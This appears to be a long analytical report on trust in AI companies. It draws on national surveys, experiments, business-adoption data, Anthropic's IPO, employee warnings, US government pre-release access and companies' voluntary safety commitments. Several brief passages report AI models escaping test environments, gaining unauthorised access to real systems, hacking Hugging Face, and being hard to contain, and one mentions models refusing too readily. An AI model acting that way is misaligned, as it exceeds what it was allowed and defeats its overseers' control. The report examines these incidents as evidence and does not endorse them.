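| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT, 2026 | Change from April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | +72.5 | +9.9 |
| Brazil | +55.5 | +8.2 |
| South Korea | +47.1 | +4.9 |
| Germany | +21.8 | +4.5 |
| United States | +18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | +11.2 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | +10.5 | +4.6 |
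| Australia | +6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | +3.0 | −3.1 |

Nigeria had the highest score, at +80.4. Laughlin describes distrust as almost entirely a problem of the rich English-speaking countries. This fits the changes in trust, since the United States, Canada and Australia were the only countries in the comparison where trust in ChatGPT fell. It fits the levels of trust less well, because Sweden and the Netherlands both score below the United States and slightly below the United Kingdom. National wealth matches the levels somewhat better than language does, but Russia scores only +12.7, and South Korea is rich and fairly trusting.

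Some of the gap may come from the surveys themselves. Edelman warns that online samples in countries with lower internet access tend to be younger, more urban and better off than the population. People in some countries also express more trust in almost anything. In Edelman's survey, 87% of people in China trusted AI, but 84% also trusted technology influencers to tell the truth about it, compared with 27% of Americans. The high Chinese figure for AI is therefore weaker evidence of trust in AI specifically than it seems.

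### Trends since 2023

Edelman found that trust in AI rose in all five countries between November 2023 and October 2025. It went up by 14 points in Brazil, 10 in the United Kingdom, 9 in China and 6 in Germany. In the United States it rose by 2 points, to 32%, but that increase could easily be due to chance, since the later survey had about 1,000 respondents.

Edelman ran its second survey just as American trust was peaking. In Morning Consult's tracker, average net trust in AI brands rose from 6.2 at the start of 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Seven of the ten brands had lower net trust that April than a year earlier. xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained 6. Gallup's yearly figures for businesses rose until 2025, then lost about half of that year's gain. Americans have thus become less trusting since autumn 2025, but Morning Consult's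 average is still above its level at the start of 2025, and Gallup's figure is still above its 2024 level.

Laughlin notes that the turn coincided with layoffs that large technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. Timing alone cannot show which of these mattered, if any did. People in other countries could also read about the chatbot incidents, yet trust in ChatGPT rose over the year in most of the countries compared. This suggests causes more specific to the United States, Canada and Australia, though the three probably don't share a single cause.

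Asking people how their trust has changed is a poor substitute for repeated surveys. When YouGov asked British adults, 20% said their trust in AI had increased over the past year and 24% said it had decreased. But Edelman, which repeated the same question, found that British trust had risen by 10 points in two years. People may have forgotten how wary they once were, or they may answer a question about change by saying how they feel about AI now.

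### The reasons people give

Morning Consult gave Americans two lists of 16 statements about AI companies, one favourable and one unfavourable. From the favourable list, respondents most often agreed that the companies make information easier to access (31%) and advance medical and scientific research (30%). From the unfavourable list, they most often agreed that people have used the companies' products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). A third agreed that the companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk, and the same share agreed that the companies collect and misuse personal data.

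People praised the companies mostly for competence. About 24% agreed that the companies were innovative and their technology impressive, twice the 12% who called their leaders credible and trustworthy. Only 13% thought the companies were open about the limitations and risks of their products, and the same share thought they were sincerely interested in limiting harm.

Many people accuse AI companies of playing down risks, even though the companies' leaders often warn about them. The most likely explanation is that the public and these leaders have different risks in mind. Only 20% agreed that AI posed a real risk of ending human civilisation. People worried about jobs or deepfakes may hear a chief executive talk about catastrophe and conclude that the company is avoiding the risks that matter to them.

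A list also suggests complaints that people had not considered. Someone who had never thought about training data may agree that companies use it without consent once they see the statement. The lists are therefore better for comparing complaints than for measuring how strongly people feel about any of them.

Edelman's survey found that 53% of Americans trusted scientists who study AI to tell the truth about generative AI, but only 43% trusted scientists who work for companies that help to develop it. In Britain the shares were 60% and 47%, while in China there was no difference. Both groups of scientists have technical expertise, so the gap in the United States and Britain probably reflects doubts about what an employee is free or willing to say.

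Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied reasons that people gave without prompting, in Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. Their software classed 31% of the posts as trusting, 26% as distrustful, 1% as both and the rest as neither. Most writers judged AI by whether it worked, but the software also detected mentions of integrity in about 11% of trusting posts and of dishonesty in about 28% of distrustful ones. People who cited the companies responsible were also more likely to be explaining distrust. The software was poor at recognising integrity, so the 11% figure in particular could be well off, and Reddit users are not a cross-section of the public. Still, the difference makes sense, because users notice a company's conduct mainly when something has gone wrong.

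About three in five Britons had a negative opinion of AI companies in autumn 2026, according to Hale (2026), *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. In the United States, Morning Consult ranked AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories of brand, counting only people who knew the brands. AI's average distrust was 25.5%, about the same as for prescription medicines, compared with 32.2% for tobacco. People still buy and rely on prescription medicines, so a high distrust ranking does not by itself predict that they will avoid AI.

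### Jobs and privacy

Fear for jobs fits some of the evidence well, provided the question is about the respondent's own prospects.

| Generation | Expect AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them (Axios) | Net trust in AI brands (Laughlin) |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 42% | +4.1 |
| Millennials | 33% | +17.7 |
| Gen X | 39% | +13.6 |
| Baby boomers | 37% | +9.3 |

Trust in AI brands is lowest in the most worried generation and highest in the least worried. Baby boomers are an exception to this pattern because they are slightly less worried than Gen X but also less trusting. The political divide is consistent with the pattern, since 40% of Democrats expect AI to harm their careers and pay, compared with 32% of Republicans.

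Fear for the country's jobs matches the age differences in trust less well. Gallup found that 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, slightly below the national figure of 79%, even though they were less trusting than average. Among people aged 45 to 59, 84% expected this. But the fear rose by 13 points among the young in the same year that their trust fell by 10. With only four generations and two points in time to compare, this is weak evidence that personal job fears reduce trust. Laid-off workers and graduates who cannot find work might also blame AI companies for problems that have other causes.

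Privacy is a more plausible explanation for distrust among older people. Baby boomers who expected AI to harm privacy over five years outnumbered those who expected it to benefit privacy by 60 percentage points, while millennials were almost evenly split. Among Americans who use AI less than once a month, 44% told Edelman that worry about data protection was a reason they did not use it more, and 43% said they did not trust the technology. Privacy fears may well keep people away from AI, but they are unlikely to explain why trust was highest among heavy users of digital services in their thirties and then fell in late 2025.

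### Distrust carried over from social media

Many people learned to distrust technology companies before ChatGPT existed, and they may have extended that distrust to AI. In Morning Consult's data, average distrust is almost identical for AI brands (25.5%) and social media brands (25.4%). Social media platforms scored −23 on using AI responsibly, not far below the −14 for AI companies.

Similar trust scores for social media and AI do not prove a common origin, and the trends count against the simple explanation that people transfer their feelings about social media to AI. Jones (2026) reported in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that worldwide trust in technology companies fell by 3 points going into 2026 in Edelman's yearly survey. Social media was the only business category in which trust rose, although it was still the least trusted. If people were transferring their feelings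 about it to AI, trust in AI should have improved a little too. An earlier Edelman survey also found that trust in AI was 26 points lower than trust in the technology sector, so people who trust the sector do not necessarily trust AI.

Carry-over looks like a more convincing explanation for particular companies. Meta AI is the only one of the ten brands that most non-users have an opinion about, presumably because they know Facebook. xAI and Meta AI, the two lowest-ranked brands with close ties to a social network, both lost about 5 points in the year to April 2026. Carry-over can also help a company. In Japan, Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind that Morning Consult tracks, and Gemini's net trust has caught up with ChatGPT's.

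### Distrust of institutions in general

People who trust nobody in authority will not trust AI companies either. Americans gave only themselves, their families and their friends positive net scores for using AI responsibly. Every institution they rated scored below zero, and the federal government scored lowest. Gen Z also reports lower trust in consumer brands generally, so part of its distrust of AI brands may have nothing to do with AI.

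National figures give this explanation mixed support. A column in The Manila Times (2026) pointed out that 39% of Americans trusted their government to do what is right, while at least half did in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people were more excited about AI. But Swedes' net trust in ChatGPT is lower than Americans', even though more Swedes trust their government.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that in a 2023 survey of Americans, people who trusted the government were more likely to support restrictions on AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This suggests that the two kinds of trust don't come from a single attitude to institutions, since they would then push views on regulation the same way. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between either kind of trust and general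 support for regulation in their newer, seven-country survey, so the 2023 pattern may not hold elsewhere.

General distrust also doesn't explain why some brands do better than others. Gemini gained 6 points in the same year that xAI lost 5.5, among the same public. It seems best to treat trust in institutions as a baseline from which people's views of particular companies vary.

### Why use does not prove that experience builds trust

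AI companies have an obvious interest in believing that people distrust them for lack of experience with AI, and many surveys seem to support that belief. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 26% of weekly AI users in Britain saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. In an American survey of August 2026, Just Capital (2026) found that 29% of daily AI users wanted an industry coalition to oversee AI, compared with 18% of all respondents. In Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, Edelman found that trust in AI was between 36 and 45 points higher among people who said generative AI had significantly improved their understanding of complex ideas than among people who said it had made no difference.

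But trust can also lead to use. Suppose that 40 people in every 100 trust AI before they have tried it. Half of them start using it, and so do 6 of the 60 who distrust it. There are now 26 users, of whom 20 trust AI, and 74 non-users, of whom 20 trust it. A survey would find

$$\frac{20}{26}\approx 77\%\ \text{of users trusting AI, against}\ \frac{20}{74}\approx 27\%\ \text{of non-users}$$

That is a gap of 50 points, wider than any of Edelman's, although using AI has not changed anyone's mind.

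Other things could also widen the gap. Well-paid office workers are more likely both to use AI at work and to expect to profit from it. People who have a bad experience may stop using AI, leaving mostly satisfied people to answer as users. Distrust also affects the answers in Edelman's comparison, because someone who distrusts a chatbot is less likely to believe its explanation and so less likely to report that it helped. Edelman calls trust and knowledge "top drivers" of enthusiasm for AI, based on a statistical model that holds several other attitudes constant. But the answers all come from a single survey, so the model cannot establish which attitude came first.

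Bad experiences do not explain much of the distrust either. Among people who use AI but reject its growing use, only 18% told Edelman they had had a very bad experience with it, and 70% said they had not.

Trends over time do not show whether using chatbots builds trust. In the United States, chatbot use kept growing after October 2025 while trust fell, so more use does not reliably bring more trust. Use could still have raised trust, but by less than bad news lowered it. In Japan, use and trust rose together, and ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of users within a year. But the Japanese already trusted Google, and that trust may have led many of them to try Gemini.

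Researchers could learn much more by following the same people from before they first use AI. It would be even better to give a random selection of non-users free access and some help for several months, then ask everyone, including those not selected, about both the product and the company. The two need separate questions because someone might well come to rely on a chatbot's answers without changing their mind about whether its developer can handle a dangerous model.

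### What experiments have found

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published from 2011 to early 2025. Only about 31 of them (12.4%) used survey experiments. Many experiments on trust are about AI systems. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), for instance, reviewed economic experiments on when people rely on AI. Very few experiments change something about the company and then measure trust in it.

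In an April 2026 experiment, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst told 403 American adults about a newly released AI model (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). A randomly chosen group read that the model was called DiscoveryAI and came from an American company. The rest read that it was called ZhengheAI and came from a Chinese company. The descriptions were otherwise the same. Both groups answered eleven questions about their trust in the AI, then talked to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

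The Chinese label lowered trust in the model's good will and integrity, which the researchers combined because people answered the two sets of questions almost identically. It made no difference to trust in its competence. The researchers report the size of the first effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of individual answers:

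$$d=\frac{\text{average}_{\text{American}}-\text{average}_{\text{Chinese}}}{\text{standard deviation}}=0.26$$

This is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the American-label group would give the higher score about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.46 for the effect size, so the true effect could be tiny or moderate.

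The product itself did not change, so the finding shows that who made the AI affected what people thought of its intentions before they had used it. But the companies were fictional, and a real developer's record might matter more than its nationality. The researchers also excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country, and people who barely notice who makes a product would presumably react less.

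The chatbot argued against each participant's opinion on either government surveillance or social media, and shifted opinions by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. It was about equally persuasive under both labels, even though people said they trusted its intentions less when it was labelled Chinese.

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found a similar pattern with real products. Users in China trusted DeepSeek slightly more than ChatGPT, and the difference was larger for emotional trust (standardised coefficient 0.131) than for trust in the AI's abilities (0.041). People who trusted institutions more also had more emotional trust in the AI. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in more than nationality, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of origin as Liu and colleagues' experiment did.

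Openness has also had some effect in experiments. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) ran a vignette experiment, in which people read short descriptions of AI companies that differed in several features. Clear explanations of the technology and signs of concern for the public, such as asking for feedback and acting on it, raised trust the most. Following outside standards also helped. Technical performance and data quality mattered less, apparently because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their purposes.

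In another experiment, 3,002 people thought better of companies that had their AI audited, and valued outside audits more than internal ones. Participants in both experiments could take the descriptions as true. But in real life a company describes its own openness, and the people who distrust it most are the least likely to believe the description.

Labels certifying that an AI system is trustworthy have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which they increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. One possible explanation, described in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), is that labels increase trust in a system people consider untrustworthy, but only up to a certain level. People may also ignore a label from an organization they have never heard of.

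In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment to find out what people want from AI regulation. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and randomly varied whether each one favoured innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

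Favouring safety over innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win. Giving authority to governments instead of companies made a difference of only about 3 points. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. For AI in the workplace, people overall had no clear preference between the two. Distrust of companies as rule-makers seems weaker than the American polls suggest, at least when people can also choose what the rules are for. But the experiment measured which proposals people preferred, and someone who distrusts companies might still choose company rules because they distrust their government even more.

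The experiments of 2025 and 2026 leave large gaps. None of these tested whether an apology after a scandal restores trust in an AI developer, or whether binding regulation makes people trust the regulated companies more. Such effects may be small, and small effects need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual significance level, a simple two-group experiment needs about

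$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. With around 200 in each group, Liu and colleagues could reliably detect effects of about 0.28 or more. An apology that moved trust by 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each group to detect, and researchers would have to ask them again months later to find out whether the effect had lasted.

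## Reading the confidence of employees, customers, investors and governments

Surveys measure people's stated confidence in AI companies. People reveal their confidence by using, buying, investing, staying or leaving. These actions are an imperfect measure of trust, even though people risk money, time or a career on them and risk nothing by answering a survey. Most people act for several reasons at once, and their view of how well a developer looks after its technology is rarely the main one.

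An act is evidence of trust only to the extent that people who trust a company are more likely to do it than people who don't:

$$\text{strength of evidence}=\frac{P(\text{act}\mid\text{trusts the company's stewardship})}{P(\text{act}\mid\text{does not})}$$

If the ratio is close to 1, the act reveals almost nothing about stewardship, however much it cost.

### Users

The share of Americans who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin, and daily and weekly users account for most of the increase. Use kept growing after October 2025, when net trust in AI brands began to fall. The share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

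Survey figures suggest that many people use chatbots without trusting AI much. About 49% of adults use chatbots, and 37% trust AI "a lot" or "some". Even if everyone in that 37% used chatbots, another 12% of adults, or about a quarter of all users, would be using them while trusting AI only a little or not at all. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate surveys taken weeks apart, but the true share is probably higher because some people who trust AI do not use chatbots.

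People can reasonably keep using a chatbot even if they distrust its developer. Someone who cancels a subscription because they think the developer is reckless loses a useful tool, and the cancellation won't change how the developer tests its next model. Users may also be relying on their own judgement. Americans trust themselves to use AI responsibly far more than they trust AI companies, and people who feel able to spot a bad answer have less need to trust the company that built the chatbot.

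Switching between rival products is better evidence of customers' trust than use alone, especially just after one company's conduct has made the news. If two chatbots are about equally good, customers can easily act on their opinion of the makers. The best-known example is the pattern of app downloads and uninstalls during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

### Business customers

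Ramp, which handles expenses and invoices for other companies, publishes a monthly index of the AI vendors its customers pay. In January 2026, 35.9% of those customers paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026). Anthropic moved ahead in April, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By October it led by 44.8% to 40.6%, and 56.8% of the businesses paid for some kind of AI (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

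It would be easy to conclude that businesses have moved their trust from OpenAI to Anthropic. But many of them pay both. The two companies' shares add up to more than the share of businesses that buy any AI, so the overlap must be at least

$$44.8\%+40.6\%-56.8\%=28.6\%$$

of all the businesses in the index. That is half of those that buy AI and nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. In January the overlap was 16%, and a year before that it was 8%, according to Kharazian, who suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another. A firm that buys both has not chosen one developer as the better steward.

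Bad news about safety did not visibly deter buyers. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Between April and October, Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose by about 10 percentage points and OpenAI's by about 8, though both might have grown faster without the incidents.

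SpaceXAI, which sells Elon Musk's Grok models, is an even clearer example of a company gaining customers without public trust. xAI is one of the most distrusted brands in America among people who know it, yet the share of Ramp's customers buying from SpaceXAI rose 2.2 points in October, to 6.3%.

Price and usefulness explain these choices better. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that some firms turn to cheaper Chinese models for particular tasks. Poor service does not always drive customers away. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* announced Anthropic's lead, but in the same article Ramp's economist complained that Claude had got worse and had frequent outages. The economist also questioned whether Anthropic's interests match its customers'. Because Anthropic charges by the token, a small piece of text, it has the same incentive as OpenAI: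 it earns more when customers use more tokens or choose more expensive models than they need.

Customers can also push a developer toward less caution. In September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and a model that refused requests too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer that wins customers by refusing less has not shown that it is a better steward, and it could be a worse one, though some of those refusals were no doubt pointless.

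Ramp's index is also a limited measure of the market because, as The Decoder points out, it covers mostly American companies and counts which ones pay a vendor, not how much they spend or use. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm, and 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Revenue therefore depends mainly on a small group of technology, finance and technical services firms, many of them backed by venture capital.

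Ramp figures are also comparable only if they use the same denominator. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* gave OpenAI 84% and Anthropic 56% in March 2026 because it counted only organisations that already used a generative AI vendor.

A firm would show clearer trust in a developer's stewardship if it paid extra because it thought the developer was safer, even though the model was no better than a rival's. Ramp's published shares cannot show which firms do this.

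### Investors

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, in the largest share offering on record. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Five days later they fell to about $76. By early December they had reached a new high of $123.20 (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026). It is hard to believe that anyone's view of Anthropic's stewardship changed as much as the share price did in those two weeks.

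A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, adjusted for time and risk. Stewardship affects the price only through its effect on those profits, which could go either way. Suppose that a careful company would be worth $100 billion if nothing went wrong, and has a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves its shares worthless. A careless version would earn more and be worth $110 billion, but its chance of disaster is 4%. Ignoring any further discount for risk, investors would value the two at

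$$0.99\times100=99\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.96\times110=105.6$$

billion dollars. The careless company is worth more although it is four times as likely to cause a disaster. Its price would fall below the careful company's only if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%. The harm to everyone else does not appear in the calculation at all, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

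Good stewardship can also be profitable, for example if customers prefer a careful developer or a scandal would bring harsh regulation. According to KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the listing that other companies would follow if Anthropic could make the right choices on safety and still be very successful. The share price is some evidence about Anthropic's success, but not about whether it made the right choices.

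Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is only modest evidence of candour. People who bought shares anyway may have trusted Anthropic to manage the risk, thought it remote, or reasoned that the value of their shares would hardly matter after a catastrophe.

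Before the offering, investors seem to have worried more about growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Its executives met major investors in October to calm their concerns as growth slowed, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. Terrats, whose company builds on Claude, adds that two clients provide nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

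The best chance to see whether investors react to news about stewardship came on 24 November. Before the market opened, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. Anthropic's shares then fell by as much as 13%, to below the offer price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear.

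One way to check is to subtract the fall in similar shares on the same day. Shortly after trading began, Moadel (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* that Anthropic was down 9%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were down 8%. That leaves about 1 percentage point specific to Anthropic, well within an ordinary day's movement for such a volatile share. The comparison is imperfect because, if investors took the report to mean that AI development would slow, they would also have sold shares in companies that supply the computing power. Moadel suggested other reasons for buyers' hesitation, including a new rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a prominent analyst.

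The shares had already fallen about 11% on their second day of trading, four days before the report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, put that fall in the context of weak technology shares and mentioned Nvidia's problems and the midterm elections as recent worries. Some later buying will come from funds that track the Nasdaq-100, which Anthropic is due to join, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026). These funds have to buy the shares of every company in the index, whatever their managers think of it.

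### Employees

Employees see more than outsiders do, so their opinion of a company's stewardship deserves more weight than any other group's. But many also own shares. According to Dina, Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, which left most of their wealth tied to the share price.

Staying at a company is weak evidence that an employee trusts it. Employees may stay because they trust the leadership, are waiting for more shares, or think someone less careful would replace them. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive, they also had a financial interest in the company's survival. Selling shares is weak evidence of distrust, since anyone with most of their wealth in one company has a good reason to sell some of their shares.

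Criticism from inside is more informative because an employee who speaks out can lose money, friends and future work. An act is a costly signal if it reveals a person's intentions because someone without them would not accept the losses it brings. Resigning in protest and giving up unvested shares is one example. Talking anonymously to a reporter requires less sacrifice, though an employee who is found out may lose their job.

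*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

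Most of this is fear of the technology. A researcher who thinks nobody knows how to control a model smarter than its makers would worry at any company. But employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. Those are doubts about the executives' good will and competence, which bear directly on whether the companies are trustworthy.

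OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company, in the replies Mills quoted, disputed that many employees were worried. The delay would be a costly signal if it was long enough to hurt the business, but outsiders do not know how long it was.

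It is also unclear how many employees share these fears. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, some of the sources didn't work there, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Sceptics may add that stories about models too powerful to release are good publicity, though that doesn't easily explain the complaints about executives.

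Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the concern was not new. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February, some in protest. Motives could be mixed, since one Anthropic researcher was leaving partly to write poetry. Axios also noted that news emerged the same week that OpenAI had dissolved its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone.

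In August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a source described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). A month later, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called this especially striking because Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity. Fortune (2026) reported one person's claim that more senior employees are more concerned. This would be important if true, because senior staff tend to know more and own more shares, but one person's impression cannot establish it.

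These departures show that some well-informed people had lost confidence, but not how common that was. Finding out would require knowing how many safety researchers left each year, how that compares with departures among other technical staff, and how many gave safety as a reason. An anonymous annual survey by an outside body would be better still. It could ask every employee whether they expected their company to delay a profitable release if a model failed its safety tests. The answers would separate doubts about the company from fear of the technology, which anonymous quotations tend to mix.

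### Governments

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

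Officials might have acted because they distrusted a company, feared the technology or had political motives. If they distrusted one developer, we would expect them to restrict it and leave equally capable rivals alone. If they feared the technology, they would restrict any sufficiently capable model, whoever made it. If their motives were political, a company's treatment would depend on its relations with the administration.

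Fear of the technology seems to explain the government's actions best. Both leading developers faced limits on new models within weeks, and the order against Anthropic covered only its two most advanced models. It also lasted only 19 days, which would be surprising if officials had thought the company fundamentally untrustworthy. But Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request. Politics may well explain some of that difference, since Anthropic had publicly defied the administration over military use of its models earlier in the year. Differences between the models might also explain it, as might a belief that OpenAI would cooperate without an order. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses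 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The framework replaces only some of officials' trust in developers with control. If participation really is voluntary, officials still depend on developers to come forward and provide the model they intend to release. Giving officials access tied to a release also does little about a powerful model that a company uses only internally, and some employees want the strongest models to stay internal.

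Companies sometimes want government control. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that two days before the export-control order, Amodei published an essay calling for binding regulation and arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough. A company that asks for inspection gives people a reason to trust it, though it may also hope the rules will hold back less careful rivals.

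In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but objected to the government's discretion, saying it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, doubted the developers' integrity and warned that they could game the benchmarks that such rules would need.

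### Comparing the signals

| Group | Signal | What it shows about trust in stewardship | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Chatbot use rose from 31% to 49% | Very little | Usefulness, habit, employers' demands |
| Business customers | 44.8% of Ramp's customers pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI | Little, since many pay both | Price, performance, different tools for different teams |
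| Investors | Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to a high of $123.20 | Little, except where stewardship affects profit | Growth, market mood, index funds |
| Employees | Anonymous warnings and resignations over safety | Real doubts among some well-informed people, in unknown numbers | Fear of the technology at any company, other reasons for leaving |
| Governments | Access before release, and a 19-day withdrawal of two models | Unwillingness to rely on developers' word alone | Fear of the technology, politics |

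## Checking whether companies keep their safety promises

A company's record of keeping its promises is better evidence of its integrity than its sales or share price. AI developers have made many voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. Some are precise enough to check, while others are so vague that a company could hardly break them. Companies have since rewritten or dropped several of these commitments.

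### How to check a promise

Checking a promise starts with its exact text and date, because news reports often leave out conditions. In 2023 the White House obtained safety commitments from 15 AI companies, but their scope changed between signings, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Seven companies signed in July, when the text covered only models more powerful than every model then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Eight more signed in September, when it covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. A July signatory could therefore argue that the commitments did not apply to a new model weaker than GPT-4, even if the September text would have covered it.

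A checker then has to decide what would count as keeping the promise, ideally before looking at the evidence. This is easy when the company sets a deadline and a test. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of getting better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027 its internal methods had to match all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date, although Anthropic judged the result itself. An outsider would also want to know how the test covered chemical weapons, which the goal mentioned, because the comparison used bounties on safeguards against biological weapons. By contrast, the White House text commits companies to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" with no deadline or test.

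Later changes to a promise's wording matter as much as the original wording. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. The company no longer had to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a public model than by stealing one. That may be right, but anyone who checked the company only against the final text would have missed the change.

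A checker needs evidence that a company didn't do what it promised before calling the promise broken. Anthropic provided such evidence itself in October 2024, when it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed, according to its policy page (Anthropic (2026)). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. When outsiders find no evidence either way, the fair verdict is "cannot be checked". That is a criticism of how the company wrote or reported on the promise, but it doesn't prove bad faith. A company can also withdraw a promise before it is due, which is neither keeping nor breaking it.

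### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments, covering the 15 original companies and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their wording, and gave each company one point or none on each indicator. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored everything separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

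| Commitment | Points available | Average score | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 3 | 35% | 3 |
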